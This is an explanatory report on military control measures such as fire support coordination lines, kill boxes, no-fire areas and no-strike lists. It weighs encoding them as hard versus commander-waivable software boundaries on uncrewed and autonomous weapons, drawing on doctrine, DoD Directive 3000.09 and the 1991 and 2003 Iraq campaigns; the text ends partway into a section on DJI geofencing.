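# Encoding Control Measures, Engagement Areas and No-Strike Lists as Hard Constraints on Uncrewed Vehicles

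## Control measures, no-strike lists and how they limit the use of force

A control measure is a line, area, altitude band, time window or instruction that a military commander uses to direct or limit forces. Commanders use control measures to keep artillery from hitting friendly aircraft, stop friendly units from shooting at each other, and keep weapons away from hospitals and other protected places. For most of their history, these limits depended on people reading them from a map or message and obeying them. Armed forces are now loading some of them into uncrewed vehicles for software to enforce, and officers, engineers and lawyers disagree about how far that should go.

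Much of the disagreement is about what each limit requires. A few limits forbid an action outright. Most only require someone to ask before acting, and several are meant to remove that requirement. The public vocabulary comes largely from the United States and NATO because they publish much of their doctrine, though they sometimes define the same word differently.

### Lines and areas that govern fire

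A fire support coordination measure speeds attacks on targets, or protects people and forces from friendly weapons. *Joint Fire Support* (2019), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on how artillery, aircraft and naval guns support troops, is the standard American account and divides these measures into two classes. Permissive measures remove a requirement to coordinate before firing, while restrictive measures add one or forbid fire. Coordinating means, roughly, telling the headquarters responsible for the ground or troops in question what one intends to attack, and getting its agreement or a warning that someone is in the way.

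The fire support coordination line is probably the hardest of these measures to classify. A land or amphibious commander draws it inside their own area, ahead of the troops, after consulting the other commanders it affects. It applies to all attacks on surface targets, from the air, land or sea and with any munition. Short of the line, the air commander has to coordinate with the land commander, who approves strikes in near real time. Beyond it, the land commander may not fire long-range rockets or artillery without coordinating with the commanders whom the attack affects, while aircraft can attack fleeting targets much more quickly. An air force drone and an army rocket launcher therefore face different rules at the same line. The Joint Chiefs class the line as permissive, with the permission applying beyond it, but they add that the air component treats the near side as restrictive. The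 definition in the U.S. Army's *Operational Terms*, in the edition that replaced that of March 2021, requires coordination on both sides, with different commanders. Under the looser definition in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024), the line denotes coordination requirements for fires by other forces that may affect the commander's operations.

Marine Corps units prefer to have the fire support coordination line close, so that their own guns can reach most targets short of it and their aircraft can attack freely beyond it. If a higher commander places it well past the range of those guns, the guns cannot reach the enemy in the strip between their maximum range and the line, and aircraft cannot attack there without asking. The Joint Chiefs call that strip a sanctuary for the enemy, and the Marines created a supplementary line, the battlefield coordination line, to close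 it. A duty to coordinate can therefore keep forces from attacking when nobody is available to coordinate quickly.

A free-fire area is the simplest permissive measure. Under the 2019 doctrine, any weapon system may fire into it without further coordination with the headquarters that set it up. Only a commander with authority over the ground, usually at division level or above, may create one. It speeds up attacks and gives aircraft a place to jettison unused bombs.

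Permission can also be partial. A brigade or division usually sets the coordinated fire line closer to the troops. Gunners may fire surface weapons beyond it without asking the commander responsible for that ground, but they must still coordinate the airspace their shells will pass through.

On the restrictive side, the 2019 definitions run from mild to severe:

- A restrictive fire area carries stated restrictions, and anyone who wants to exceed them must first coordinate with the headquarters that established it. A battalion or larger unit normally sets one.
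- A restrictive fire line lies between friendly forces that are moving toward each other. The commander whom both forces share sets it, and neither force may fire across it, or let the effects of its fire cross it, without coordinating with the other.
- A no-fire area bars both fires and their effects. A unit of any size may establish one, often as a radius around a point.

Even the no-fire area has two exceptions. The headquarters that established it may approve fire into it, one mission at a time. If an enemy inside the area attacks a friendly force, the commander under attack may also respond, without seeking approval, with the minimum force needed for immediate protection. The second exception is hard to encode in software because it depends on that commander's judgement.

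### Measures that govern airspace

Airspace coordinating measures reserve or organise airspace so that its users do not endanger each other. Subordinate units request them, and the airspace control authority, who is normally also the joint air component commander, approves them.

A restricted operations zone is airspace reserved for a particular activity, such as refuelling or close air support. Under the 2019 American doctrine, manned and unmanned aircraft must get authorisation from the organisation that owns the zone before they enter. An air corridor is a route that friendly aircraft follow so that their own side's air defences do not fire on them. A coordinating altitude is a height at which responsibility passes from one set of controllers to another, and all airspace users, including artillery units firing through it, must coordinate before crossing it. A no-fly area is stricter than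 any of these because it bars all aircraft except those that the responsible commander and controlling agency authorise.

Even specialists have not always understood whom such a zone binds. Roberts, Shafer and Pope (2022) write in *Coordination Measures* that for years they wrongly believed a restricted zone protected the aircraft orbiting inside it from friendly artillery and rockets. They found more than 160 different uses of airspace measures, and some measures were listed as fire measures in one joint publication and as airspace measures in another. In 2010, working groups agreed on five basic airspace measures and on the rule that no airspace user may fly or shoot through them without coordinating. By December of that year they had cut a list of 168 uses to 97, in seven categories. NATO uses the same seven categories in its 2024 doctrine and warns that unannounced transit, by aircraft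 or by fires, may result in friendly fire.

Some American and NATO definitions still differ. In the Joint Chiefs' 2019 usage, a "coordination level" is the height below which fixed-wing aircraft normally do not fly, which leaves the lower airspace to helicopters. In NATO's 2024 usage, it is a height that divides responsibility for controlling the airspace, which is close to what Americans call the coordinating altitude. Ground commanders also often separate aircraft from artillery informally by time, distance or altitude, and staffs do not normally plot these arrangements on a map. The detailed American manual, *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Airspace Control* (2023), comes from ALSSA, the centre that writes shared tactics for the US services, and is closed to the public.

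### Kill boxes and engagement areas

A kill box is a three-dimensional block that combines a fire measure on the ground with an airspace measure above it. The commander whom the strikes support establishes it in consultation with neighbours and superiors. Inside it, aircraft may attack surface targets without further coordination with that commander and without terminal attack control, in which a qualified controller clears each aircraft to release its weapons. The Army also defines a "purple" kill box, which allows missile and artillery fire from land or sea as well.

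The 2019 doctrine gives forces assigned to a kill box more freedom to act, but it also has restrictive features that keep non-participating aircraft and ground units out. NATO's 2024 definition instead describes the kill box as a three-dimensional reference system, and treats it as a permissive measure when forces attack targets they had not planned in advance. The current American manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), is also closed to the public, so the 2019 and 2024 definitions are the ones readers can check.

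A kill box removes a duty to coordinate but, despite its name, does not turn what is inside into a target. The Joint Chiefs say of kill boxes, free-fire areas and coordinated fire lines that designation "is not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area". Suppose the operator of an armed drone sees a truck in an active kill box. The operator does not have to call the land commander or wait for a controller's clearance. The operator must still establish, from information other than the box's coordinates, that the truck is a lawful target, that the expected harm to civilians would not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and that the orders in force allow the attack.

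Unlike kill boxes, some control measures change who may be fired on by shifting the burden of identification. NATO's weapons free zone, for example, surrounds an important site, and air defenders there may fire at any target they have not positively identified as friendly.

The Army edition that replaced the one of March 2021 defines an engagement area as an area where the commander masses effects to contain and destroy an enemy force. A defending commander might choose a valley, place obstacles to slow the attacker there and point weapons at it. The commander uses the area to show where the fight is intended to happen and to assign work to the commander's own units. It doesn't waive coordination or forbid anything, and other limits still apply inside it. Much of the remaining instruction comes from engagement criteria, which state the circumstances in which a unit opens fire on an enemy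 force, and engagement priority, which gives the order in which the unit takes on enemy systems. A machine given only the outline of the engagement area would have the intended location of the fight but very little information about how to conduct it.

### No-strike and restricted target lists

In the Army's terms, a no-strike list contains objects or entities, such as hospitals, that international law or the rules of engagement protect from the effects of military operations. A restricted target list contains valid targets that forces may attack only under conditions a commander has set for operational reasons. For example, if the force wants to use a bridge next week, the commander might allow attacks on it only with approval or only with certain weapons.

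Intelligence staff vet each proposed target to establish what it is. If they confirm that it is protected, they put it on the no-strike list, and it cannot become a target unless it loses that protection. If the vetting leads only to restrictions, it goes on the restricted target list and remains a target. Those restrictions bind the force until the commander who approved them, or a higher authority, relaxes them. Where an object on the no-strike list is protected by law, a commander cannot waive that protection, though the object can lose it if the facts change. The 2019 edition of the joint doctrine expanded its treatment of the two lists expressly to distinguish them.

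Staff must also turn list entries into boundaries. The Joint Chiefs tell the joint fires element, the staff cell that coordinates fires across the services, to review both lists and build suitable fire support measures for every fire plan, and warn that failing to do so may result in death or injury to civilians near a target. A typical measure is a no-fire area around a hospital. The list identifies the hospital, and someone then has to decide how wide the area should be, based on how far a weapon's effects reach.

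### How measures take effect

Two orders carry most of this to the people who fly. The air tasking order assigns sorties and forces to targets and missions. The airspace control order gives the details of the approved airspace measures. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Airspace Control* (2014), it also includes air defence and fire support measures, and staffs publish it either as part of the air tasking order or separately. The process runs in outline as follows:

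1. A unit that needs a measure sends a request through its component headquarters.
2. The airspace control authority's staff compare the requests and resolve conflicts, passing those they cannot settle to the joint force commander.
3. The authority publishes the result in the airspace control order, on a cycle that planners match to that of the air tasking order, which is usually daily.
4. Between issues, the authority may let an air operations centre agree changes directly with the affected users before a formal amendment follows.

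Units also share fire support measures separately, sending messages, database updates or map overlays to higher, lower and adjacent units through command and fire support channels. Most measures have an effective time. When a commander changes one, the operations staff should confirm that every liaison element has received the change, since a unit using the old measure may fire on friendly forces.

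The Army defines rules of engagement, which are separate from control measures, as directives that set out the circumstances and limitations under which US forces start or continue combat with other forces. Control measures mostly govern where and when force may be used and who must agree to it. Rules of engagement govern whom forces may attack, on what provocation and with how much force, and they apply on both sides of any control line. An attack must satisfy both. A strike inside a free-fire area may still breach the rules of engagement, and a strike on an unmistakable enemy tank may be barred because the tank is short of a coordination line and no one has coordinated the strike.

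Uncrewed aircraft are already subject to this system. The Joint Chiefs of Staff stated in 2014 that the principles of airspace control for manned flight normally apply to them too, with special consideration because they are hard to see and do not always give a clear radar signature. NATO's 2024 doctrine includes an "unmanned aircraft area" for them.

### From measures to boundaries in software

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, ground vehicle, surface vessel or underwater craft with nobody on board. A remote operator, software or both may steer it. Some one-way attack drones are both vehicle and weapon, so the limits on where the vehicle goes and where the weapon lands begin to merge.

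A geofence is a software boundary that keeps a vehicle inside an area (keep-in) or outside it (keep-out). It is usually a polygon defined by a list of coordinates, often with a floor, a ceiling and a start and end time. The vehicle compares its estimated position with the polygon many times a second and turns, stops, lands or alerts the operator as it approaches the edge. Airspace control can be positive, where controllers track and direct each aircraft, or procedural, where users follow orders agreed in advance. A geofence is close to procedural control, except that the vehicle's software applies the limits automatically.

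Whether the vehicle may ever cross depends on the kind of constraint. A hard constraint may not be broken whatever the gain. A soft constraint may be broken at a cost. For a planner choosing a route *x*, let *f(x)* be the cost of the route in minutes and *g(x)* the distance by which it intrudes into a forbidden zone, zero if it stays out. The hard version is

minimise *f(x)* subject to *g(x)* = 0,

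and the soft version is

minimise *f(x)* + *w* · *g(x)*,

where the weight *w* is the price of each metre of intrusion. Say that cutting a corner 500 metres deep saves six minutes. At a price of one minute per 100 metres the intrusion costs five minutes, and the planner cuts the corner. At two minutes per 100 metres it costs ten, and the planner goes round. Under the hard version no saving is large enough. But if a new zone appears on top of the vehicle, the hard problem has no solution at all, and the designer must have decided beforehand what the vehicle then does.

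A hard constraint limits what the planning software can do, but it does not determine who may change the boundary. A planner could treat a restricted operations zone as a hard constraint and still enter it once its owner grants permission, provided that the designers built a way for that permission to reach the vehicle. Without one, the vehicle follows a stricter rule than the one the commander issued.

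| Measure | What it limits | Can authority lift it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fire support coordination line | Weapon effects on surface targets, with different duties on each side | Yes; the commander who set it approves strikes short of it and can move it |
| Free-fire area | Nothing; it removes a duty to coordinate | The commander can cancel it; law and rules of engagement apply throughout |
| Restrictive fire area | Weapon effects above a stated level | Yes, by coordination with the headquarters that set it |
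| Restrictive fire line | A weapon's path and effects | Yes, by coordination with the other force |
| No-fire area | Fires into the area and their effects | Yes, mission by mission; also an exception for immediate protection |
| Restricted operations zone | A vehicle's position and, for NATO, a weapon's path | Yes, the owner can authorise entry |
| Air corridor | A vehicle's position | Yes, the airspace control authority can change it |
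| Coordinating altitude | A vehicle's position and a weapon's path | Users may cross after coordinating |
| Kill box | The position of outsiders; for participants it removes a duty | Yes, the commander who set it can change or close it |
| Engagement area | Nothing by itself; it marks where a commander means to fight | The commander can redraw it |
| No-strike list | An object | Not where law protects the object, unless it loses that protection |
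| Restricted target list | An object | Yes, on the stated conditions or with approval |

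## The case for boundaries that a machine cannot cross

Supporters of enforced boundaries accept that commanders can lift or move most control measures. But they argue that once a commander has set a boundary and launched the vehicle, the vehicle's own software should not be able to carry an attack across it, however valuable the target looks.

The argument matters most for autonomous weapons, which the US Department of Defense defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, identifies the main difficulty with these weapons as the fact that conditions in the surroundings trigger the attack, so the person who activated the weapon has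 not chosen the particular target, or the exact time and place. An enforced boundary restores some of that choice. The operator still does not know which truck the weapon will attack, but knows that the truck will be inside a particular two-kilometre square and that the attack will come before half past two.

### Checking a line and checking a target

Take a commander who allows attacks in a rectangle on the map between two times. If the target's position is (*x*, *y*) and the time is *t*, the software may release a weapon only when

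*x*₁ ≤ *x* ≤ *x*₂, *y*₁ ≤ *y* ≤ *y*₂ and *t*₁ ≤ *t* ≤ *t*₂.

To check whether a point is inside an irregular shape, the program extends a straight line from the point past the edge of the map and counts how many sides of the shape it crosses. An odd number means the point is inside. A tester can check the program's answer for any position with a ruler. Because the rule is so short, engineers can also prove that the code is correct for every position instead of testing only a sample.

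Nobody can write a comparable rule for "enemy supply truck". Developers instead train a neural network on pictures and estimate its error rate by testing it on others, and a good estimate takes many trials. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, its true error rate *p* could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ only falls to 0.05 when *np* is about 3. Supporting a claim of fewer than one mistake in 1,000 therefore takes around 3,000 flawless trials. Even then, the claim covers only conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy will try to change those conditions with paint, netting and decoys. Testing a system's judgement of whether the civilian harm from a strike would be excessive is harder still, because there is no set of correct answers to compare it with.

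Supporters conclude that designers should enforce the boundary in a small, separate monitor with veto power rather than in the complicated software. The monitor can work without an explanation of why the planner chose a route or target. Flight tests are needed to determine whether it can act early enough on a fast vehicle.

### Working without a data link

The obvious alternative to a boundary is a person who can call the weapon off remotely, which requires a data link. *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes this link as the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. When jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most of these systems crash or drift off course. Armed forces want autonomy largely so that vehicles can keep working after that happens. The person who could call the weapon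 off is therefore most likely to be out of contact on the missions where the vehicle has the most freedom.

A vehicle can enforce a boundary stored on board without receiving a message, but it must know its position, and the jamming that cuts its link may also disrupt positioning. Its clock is less vulnerable. A drone with a maximum ground speed of 100 kilometres an hour that must end its mission after thirty minutes cannot get more than 50 kilometres from its launch point, even if it is completely lost. A time limit therefore also works as a crude area limit.

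### A limit on the worst case

Commanders also get a limit they can reason about before launch. Let *N* be the number of civilian vehicles the weapon comes across while free to attack, and *e* the chance that it mistakes any one for a target. The expected number of mistaken attacks is *e* × *N*, up to the number of munitions available. Testing gives only an uncertain estimate of *e*, but the commander controls *N* fairly directly through the size of the box and the length of the window.

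To illustrate the scale with invented figures, suppose the countryside holds two civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and six more drive into a square with two-kilometre sides each hour. A square with sides ten times longer has ten times the perimeter, so sixty would drive into it each hour.

| | 2 km × 2 km, 30 minutes | 20 km × 20 km, 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles the weapon could meet | 11 | 1,160 |
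| Expected mistakes if *e* is 1 in 200 | 0.055 | 5.8 |
| Expected mistakes if *e* is 1 in 20 | 0.55 | 58 |

If testers measured an error rate of 1 in 200 but the real rate were ten times higher, the weapon would still make at most one mistake in the small box about nine times in ten. In the large box it would probably run out of munitions first. If the commander can find a box with no civilians in it, the error rate on civilian vehicles hardly matters.

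The boundary is also useful to people outside it. A neighbouring battalion can plan its movement around the box without knowing how the weapon recognises a target.

### DoD Directive 3000.09

American policy contains a version of this argument. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing a November 2012 version. It requires developers to put autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons through testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that they will complete engagements within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing.

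An operator may let the engagement run past the original limit while the link is working, but when the link is down the machine cannot ask and can only terminate the engagement. In effect, the department lets people extend the machine's permission but forbids the machine to extend it itself, which is close to what supporters of enforced boundaries ask for.

Scharre (2023) points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a commentary for the Center for a New American Security, that the 2012 text limited only time. Scharre led the working group that drafted it. On this reading of the new wording, the department cannot field an autonomous weapon without bounds in time and geography.

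That seems right, but the rule is much looser than a geofence. It sets no maximum time or area. If a commander intends a two-day search of a whole province, a weapon that stays within those limits complies. The rule also does not prescribe a mechanism, so a fuel limit or a timer might work as well as a stored polygon. Scharre also notes that the department softened the purpose of testing, which in 2012 was to "ensure" that weapons behaved as required and is now to provide sufficient confidence that they will. The directive does not cover mines or unarmed vehicles.

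Approval also depends on where a weapon will operate. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. If a service modifies an approved weapon so that its intended operating environment differs substantially, the weapon needs a new review. A city version of a munition approved for open desert would probably need one. Some defensive weapons do not need the senior review, but the rule on time and area still applies to them.

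The directive's division of testing work also helps the supporters' case. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for every element of a weapon that does not use AI, and a geofence can be such an element. For AI, the same official works with the department's chief AI officer on testable requirements for carrying out a set of ethical principles, which is a much more open-ended job.

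Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. A spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon when the trade news site DefenseScoop (2023) asked. The trade site Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, which suggests that the geographic clause mostly formalized what developers already expected to do. The site also reported that the deputy secretary can waive most of the review for urgent military need. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report waivers, including the weapon, the reason and the expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

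The directive's wording may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Trump on 5 June, gave the secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense) 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The deadline fell on 3 September. In July, Just Security, a law and policy site, described the update as pending, and the 2023 edition appears to be the latest public version.

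A revision could strengthen the time-and-area rule or dilute it. The White House wants AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Nobody can supervise a vehicle this way while it is out of contact. Its memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A boundary that only the manufacturer could move would probably violate this requirement.

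In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the pace and asked the Pentagon how it would mitigate the risks if a revision compressed testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over force (Gallego, 2026). Two days earlier, the Senate Armed Services Committee had finished a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee would require weapons to have operator supervision, a means of intervening or terminating, fail-safes for manual control, and records of how the system selected targets. That list does not include a limit on area or duration. The bill's prospects were uncertain, and on 22 October the Center for American Progress was still arguing for such provisions in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use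 of AI*. For now, the geographic rule seems to rest on a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite without Congress.

### Declared areas in current practice

Public evidence that any force now confines autonomous attacks to a declared area and time window is thin. Ukraine is the natural place to look, since drones fly roughly 80 per cent of strike missions there on both sides, by the estimate of CSIS. But a typical strike with a single first-person-view drone still takes three to six people, including a commander who makes the decision to attack. Automatic target recognition and navigation aids are routine in Ukraine. The analysts write that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything by itself, and that Russia has come closest with one called the V2U. (They later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, which is hard to reconcile with that.)

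An engagement box for the machine adds little as long as a person picks each target. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, keeps drones out of each other's way, but CSIS describes no function that lets a commander open an area for machines to attack on their own.

Scharre cites two American air and missile defences, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, as systems whose modes vary in autonomy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts certain supervised weapons from senior review if they attack equipment rather than people, in local defence of a base or a crewed platform against sudden or massed attack. These weapons therefore fight roughly where the base or platform is. The 2023 text extended the exemption to supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, without requiring that the defence be local. The defended area may then move with the vehicle, so a fixed line on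 a map would not describe it.

Just Security reported that some other weapons could act fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy limit them to semi-autonomous use. Supporters of enforced boundaries would want to close this gap, because a written rule does not stop an operator under pressure from switching modes. It is also unclear what restrains loitering munitions, which circle until they find something to attack, and collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is developing to fly with its fighters. Unless the Pentagon discusses individual reviews, outsiders cannot tell whether these weapons have engagement boxes, or who can edit them.

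Official statements do not settle it either. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require that; it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and sets out how officials may approve weapons that select and attack targets without further involvement from an operator.

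### What supporters concede

A boundary limits where and when a machine may attack, but not whom. Boulanin and colleagues identify three kinds of control, one of which is limits on area, duration, target type and effects. They want states to combine these limits with control of the environment, such as keeping civilians out of the area, and with supervision by someone who can intervene. They say these measures can reduce unpredictability, or at least compensate for it. They also urge states to base new rules on human duties rather than technological fixes. Supporters of hard boundaries can accept all of this and still argue that the enforced boundary should come first, because it keeps working when the supervisor loses contact.

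The mathematics also depends on accurate inputs. If a staff officer types the wrong grid reference, a monitor that works perfectly will still enforce the wrong square. The calculation about civilian vehicles assumed that somebody had counted the traffic.

Hard boundaries can have serious military disadvantages. An enemy launcher fifty metres past the line survives, and an enemy who works out where the line runs can shelter behind it, as already happens with a distant fire support coordination line. A rigid boundary would also prevent a drone from using the immediate-protection exception to a no-fire area. CSIS makes a related argument about autonomy in general, that endless caution is itself harmful because Russia learns from every engagement while others deliberate. Supporters of hard boundaries reply that a commander who wants more reach can draw a larger area, and will then know how much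 more risk comes with it.

That reply assumes that a commander draws the engagement box. CSIS argues that the decision to strike is moving from individual drones to the software that assigns targets to many of them, and wants the Pentagon to treat that software as a weapon in its own right. The House Armed Services Committee has moved in that direction with a bill that would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. If planning software proposes the boxes and a tired officer accepts them in bulk, every vehicle can stay inside its box even though nobody really chose where to put it.

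## The case for boundaries that commanders can waive

The opposing case is that most control measures, even the no-fire area, are worded to allow exceptions with approval. An engineer who encodes one of them as an absolute prohibition has therefore changed the commander's order. This argument covers nearly everything on the map except objects that the law protects.

### Passage with coordination

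The officers who simplified the American airspace control measures wrote rules that let users pass through after coordinating, even in a no-fly area. They wanted a measure to protect the aircraft inside it without restricting combat operations, according to an article by Roberts and colleagues for the Air Land Sea Application Center (now ALSSA). The article is dated May 2022 but covers work from 2010 to 2012, so it is better evidence of what the drafters wanted than of what staffs do today.

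Suppose a drone is orbiting in a restricted zone when an infantry company on the far side calls for artillery that would have to fire through the zone. Under the rule, the battery contacts the zone's controller, who sends the drone higher for a few minutes, and the battery fires. If the drone's software enforces its altitude band as a hard constraint, the controller cannot move it, and the company has to wait for artillery.

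The rule seems to have lasted. The U.S. Air Force's *Control Below the Coordinating Altitude* (2023) still applies it to the coordinating altitude, and that document cites a July 2025 memorandum despite the year in its header.

Close air support has a stricter kind of waiver. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterland Operations* (2020) uses the term "danger close" for an attack so near friendly troops that the chance of incapacitating one of them exceeds 1 in 1,000. The attack can still go ahead, but the supported commander must accept responsibility for the risk and pass their initials through the controller to the aircraft, so everyone involved knows who waived the limit for that attack.

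### The coordination line in 1991

Officers have argued for decades about the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, when a fire support coordination line helped Iraqi forces escape. In a US Air Force CADRE Paper, Laughbaum writes that General Charles Horner, the air commander, required the Army either to list an attack beyond the line in the air tasking order or to get clearance from the air operations staff when it wanted to strike. Clearance typically took between 30 minutes and two hours. Horner's rule was stricter than joint doctrine, which treated the line as permissive. He wanted to keep Army missiles from hitting friendly aircraft and fighters from hitting Army helicopters.

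The Army's corps commanders responded by moving the line. On 27 February, as the Iraqis retreated from Kuwait, VII Corps pushed it to about 80 kilometres beyond its forward troops. XVIII Airborne Corps moved its own line north of the Euphrates, where it had no troops and no plans to send any, so that its Apache helicopters could attack without Air Force clearance. Aircraft could then strike short of those lines only when a forward air controller directed them. Nearly all the controllers were farther south, in Kuwait, so Iraqi columns on a causeway near the river were largely safe from aircraft for 15 hours, until General Norman Schwarzkopf, the theatre commander, pulled XVIII Airborne Corps's line back. He left the VII Corps line in place, although Horner pleaded for a change, and two Republican Guard divisions escaped to Iraq.

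The accounts disagree about who was at fault. Zook (1992), in *The Fire Support Coordination Line*, a thesis for the Army's staff college, writes that Horner moved the VII Corps line and that the corps begged for aircraft. He also cites an estimate that at least 50 to 60 per cent of the Republican Guard divisions got out with their equipment. Hall, an Army officer who studied the same war, blames a lack of consensus about who was responsible for combat beyond the line. In 1998, *Joint Fire Drill*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, still gave the airmen's version, that Army artillery could not reach the fleeing Iraqis and the Air Force had no permission to attack them. Laughbaum and Zook do agree that aircraft needed a controller to attack short of the line, and that none was close enough.

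This history supports waivable boundaries slightly less than it first appears to, because the 1991 line was already waivable. The Army could ask for clearance beyond it, and aircraft could attack short of it with a controller, but nobody could meet those terms in time. A limit that takes two hours to waive is effectively absolute for anyone chasing a moving column. Commanders who found asking too slow also redrew the line so they wouldn't have to ask, which hindered the other service.

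Soldiers did not object to control measures in general, either. Zook reports an Army survey after the war in which 378 of 422 respondents agreed that control measures had ensured cooperation between units, and 49 found them too restrictive. Nobody screened the respondents for first-hand knowledge, but their complaints often concerned this line. A brigade fire support officer described firing beyond it as "painful".

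### The same line in 2003

The RAND study *Beyond Close Air Support* recommends replacing the line, as technology permits, with a more flexible grid of kill boxes. Much of the reason comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the land commander initially placed the line 140 kilometres beyond friendly troops. In its after-action report, the Third Infantry Division, which led the Army's advance, said the normal distance was 30 to 40 kilometres and complained of a "dead space" between the area it could influence and the area the air commander was attacking.

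According to RAND, V Corps, the division's parent headquarters, considered every kill box short of the line closed unless its air support centre opened it, and the centre lacked the communications equipment to manage so large an area. The Marines, under the same line, drew a battlefield coordination line much closer to their troops and opened every kill box beyond it. RAND judged that the Marines' method used aircraft more efficiently. Both forces could open and close boxes but chose different defaults, and a programmer who encodes a waivable measure also has to choose one.

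Some accounts defend the Army's method. *Joint Fires as They Were Meant to Be*, published by the Association of the United States Army, calls V Corps's use of aircraft short of the line uniquely successful at hitting valid targets and avoiding friendly fire. The Third Infantry Division thought the corps found moving targets faster than the air commander's staff did on the far side, where planning an attack took 72 to 96 hours. Aircraft could attack there without coordination, but on one occasion they attacked 200 revetments, the earth banks that shelter vehicles, after the vehicles had left.

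### Self-defence and rescue

Troops in trouble may need a limit lifted faster than any headquarters can act. On 4 March 2002, Army Rangers flew to Takur Ghar, a mountain in Afghanistan, after a team had failed to recover a Navy SEAL who had fallen from a helicopter. RAND recounts that enemy fire brought down the first Ranger helicopter, and the survivors were too few to clear the fighters above them. Air Force personnel on the ridge called in strafing runs and then bombs, closer to their own position than forces normally consider safe. A drone hard-coded to keep the normal safe distance from friendly troops could not have carried out those strikes.

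Three months earlier, a controller with the team supporting Hamid Karzai had changed the batteries in an unfamiliar GPS receiver. The receiver reset to its own coordinates, the controller passed them on, and a B-52 bombed the team, killing three American soldiers and several Afghan fighters. RAND suggests using equipment that tags the operator's own position.

Together, these two strikes make a better case for waivable limits than either does alone. An absolute buffer would have prevented the accident but also the defence of the Rangers, while no buffer would have allowed both. A system that blocks the release until the controller confirms a strike on their own position would probably have stopped the first bomb and allowed the later ones.

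Written rules make similar allowances. Sample rules of engagement in a US Army manual on urban operations, hosted by the document archive The Black Vault, put hospitals, churches and schools off limits except in self-defence, and power stations off limits without approval from above division level. Someone under fire has to judge whether the self-defence exception applies, while approval for a power station can come by radio if the radio works.

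Joint doctrine also made an exception for people who could not communicate. The Third Infantry Division's report quotes a passage that allowed forces unable to coordinate to attack beyond the coordination line in exceptional circumstances, at a greater risk of friendly fire. The division took this to mean that its troops could return effective fire from beyond the line without permission if they could not reach higher headquarters.

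### Fast advances and small drones

The invasion of 2003 also shows how quickly a sensible boundary can end up in the wrong place. RAND reports that the Third Infantry Division covered more than 500 kilometres in three days. At about 170 kilometres a day, the leading troops would reach a line drawn 140 kilometres ahead of them in around 20 hours, before a typical daily airspace control order expired. The division noted that when the line moved with the troops instead of with the air tasking cycle, targets that planners had assigned as deep strikes ended up on the near side. It proposed that crews get an update from an airborne controller when they checked in. A pilot can act on a radioed update, but an uncrewed vehicle with a locked boundary needs somebody with the authority and the means to move that boundary in flight.

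Small drones make the airspace harder to manage because there are so many of them. *Controlling the Low Airspace*, a workshop report from NATO's mountain warfare centre (MWCOE), describes platoons and companies flying their own drones below about 300 metres, in the same valleys as helicopters and with only partial knowledge of one another. It concludes that central management of all this traffic is "neither realistic nor necessary". It favours altitude bands, time windows and designated areas, with enough communication for units to tell each other what is flying. The controllers who already direct air strikes would help units coordinate, without trying to command every drone.

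Suppose the pilots of sixty company drones each ask once an hour to cross a boundary, and a controller needs two minutes to check each request. The controller then has two hours of work every hour. Unless the companies can waive boundaries themselves, their pilots will stop asking.

American doctrine already allows some of this flexibility. The U.S. Air Force notes that planners typically need not list smaller drones in the air tasking order unless their altitudes would cause a conflict, and that control below the coordinating altitude often passes to the ground force's own controllers. But it also lists unsettled questions, including who has authority when drones, loitering munitions, crewed aircraft and artillery conflict, and whether a loitering munition counts as an aircraft or as fires. Until somebody decides, it may be unclear whether the owner of the airspace or the commander who set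 the fire measure can permit a loitering munition to cross a boundary.

### DJI's change from blocking to warning

The civilian manufacturer DJI, a Chinese company that is the world's largest drone maker, has moved from blocking flights to warning pilots. It introduced geofencing in 2013 to keep pilots from straying over places such as airports, prisons and government buildings. Fortune (2015) reported that DJI's drones then warned pilots through an app and would not enter restricted airspace.

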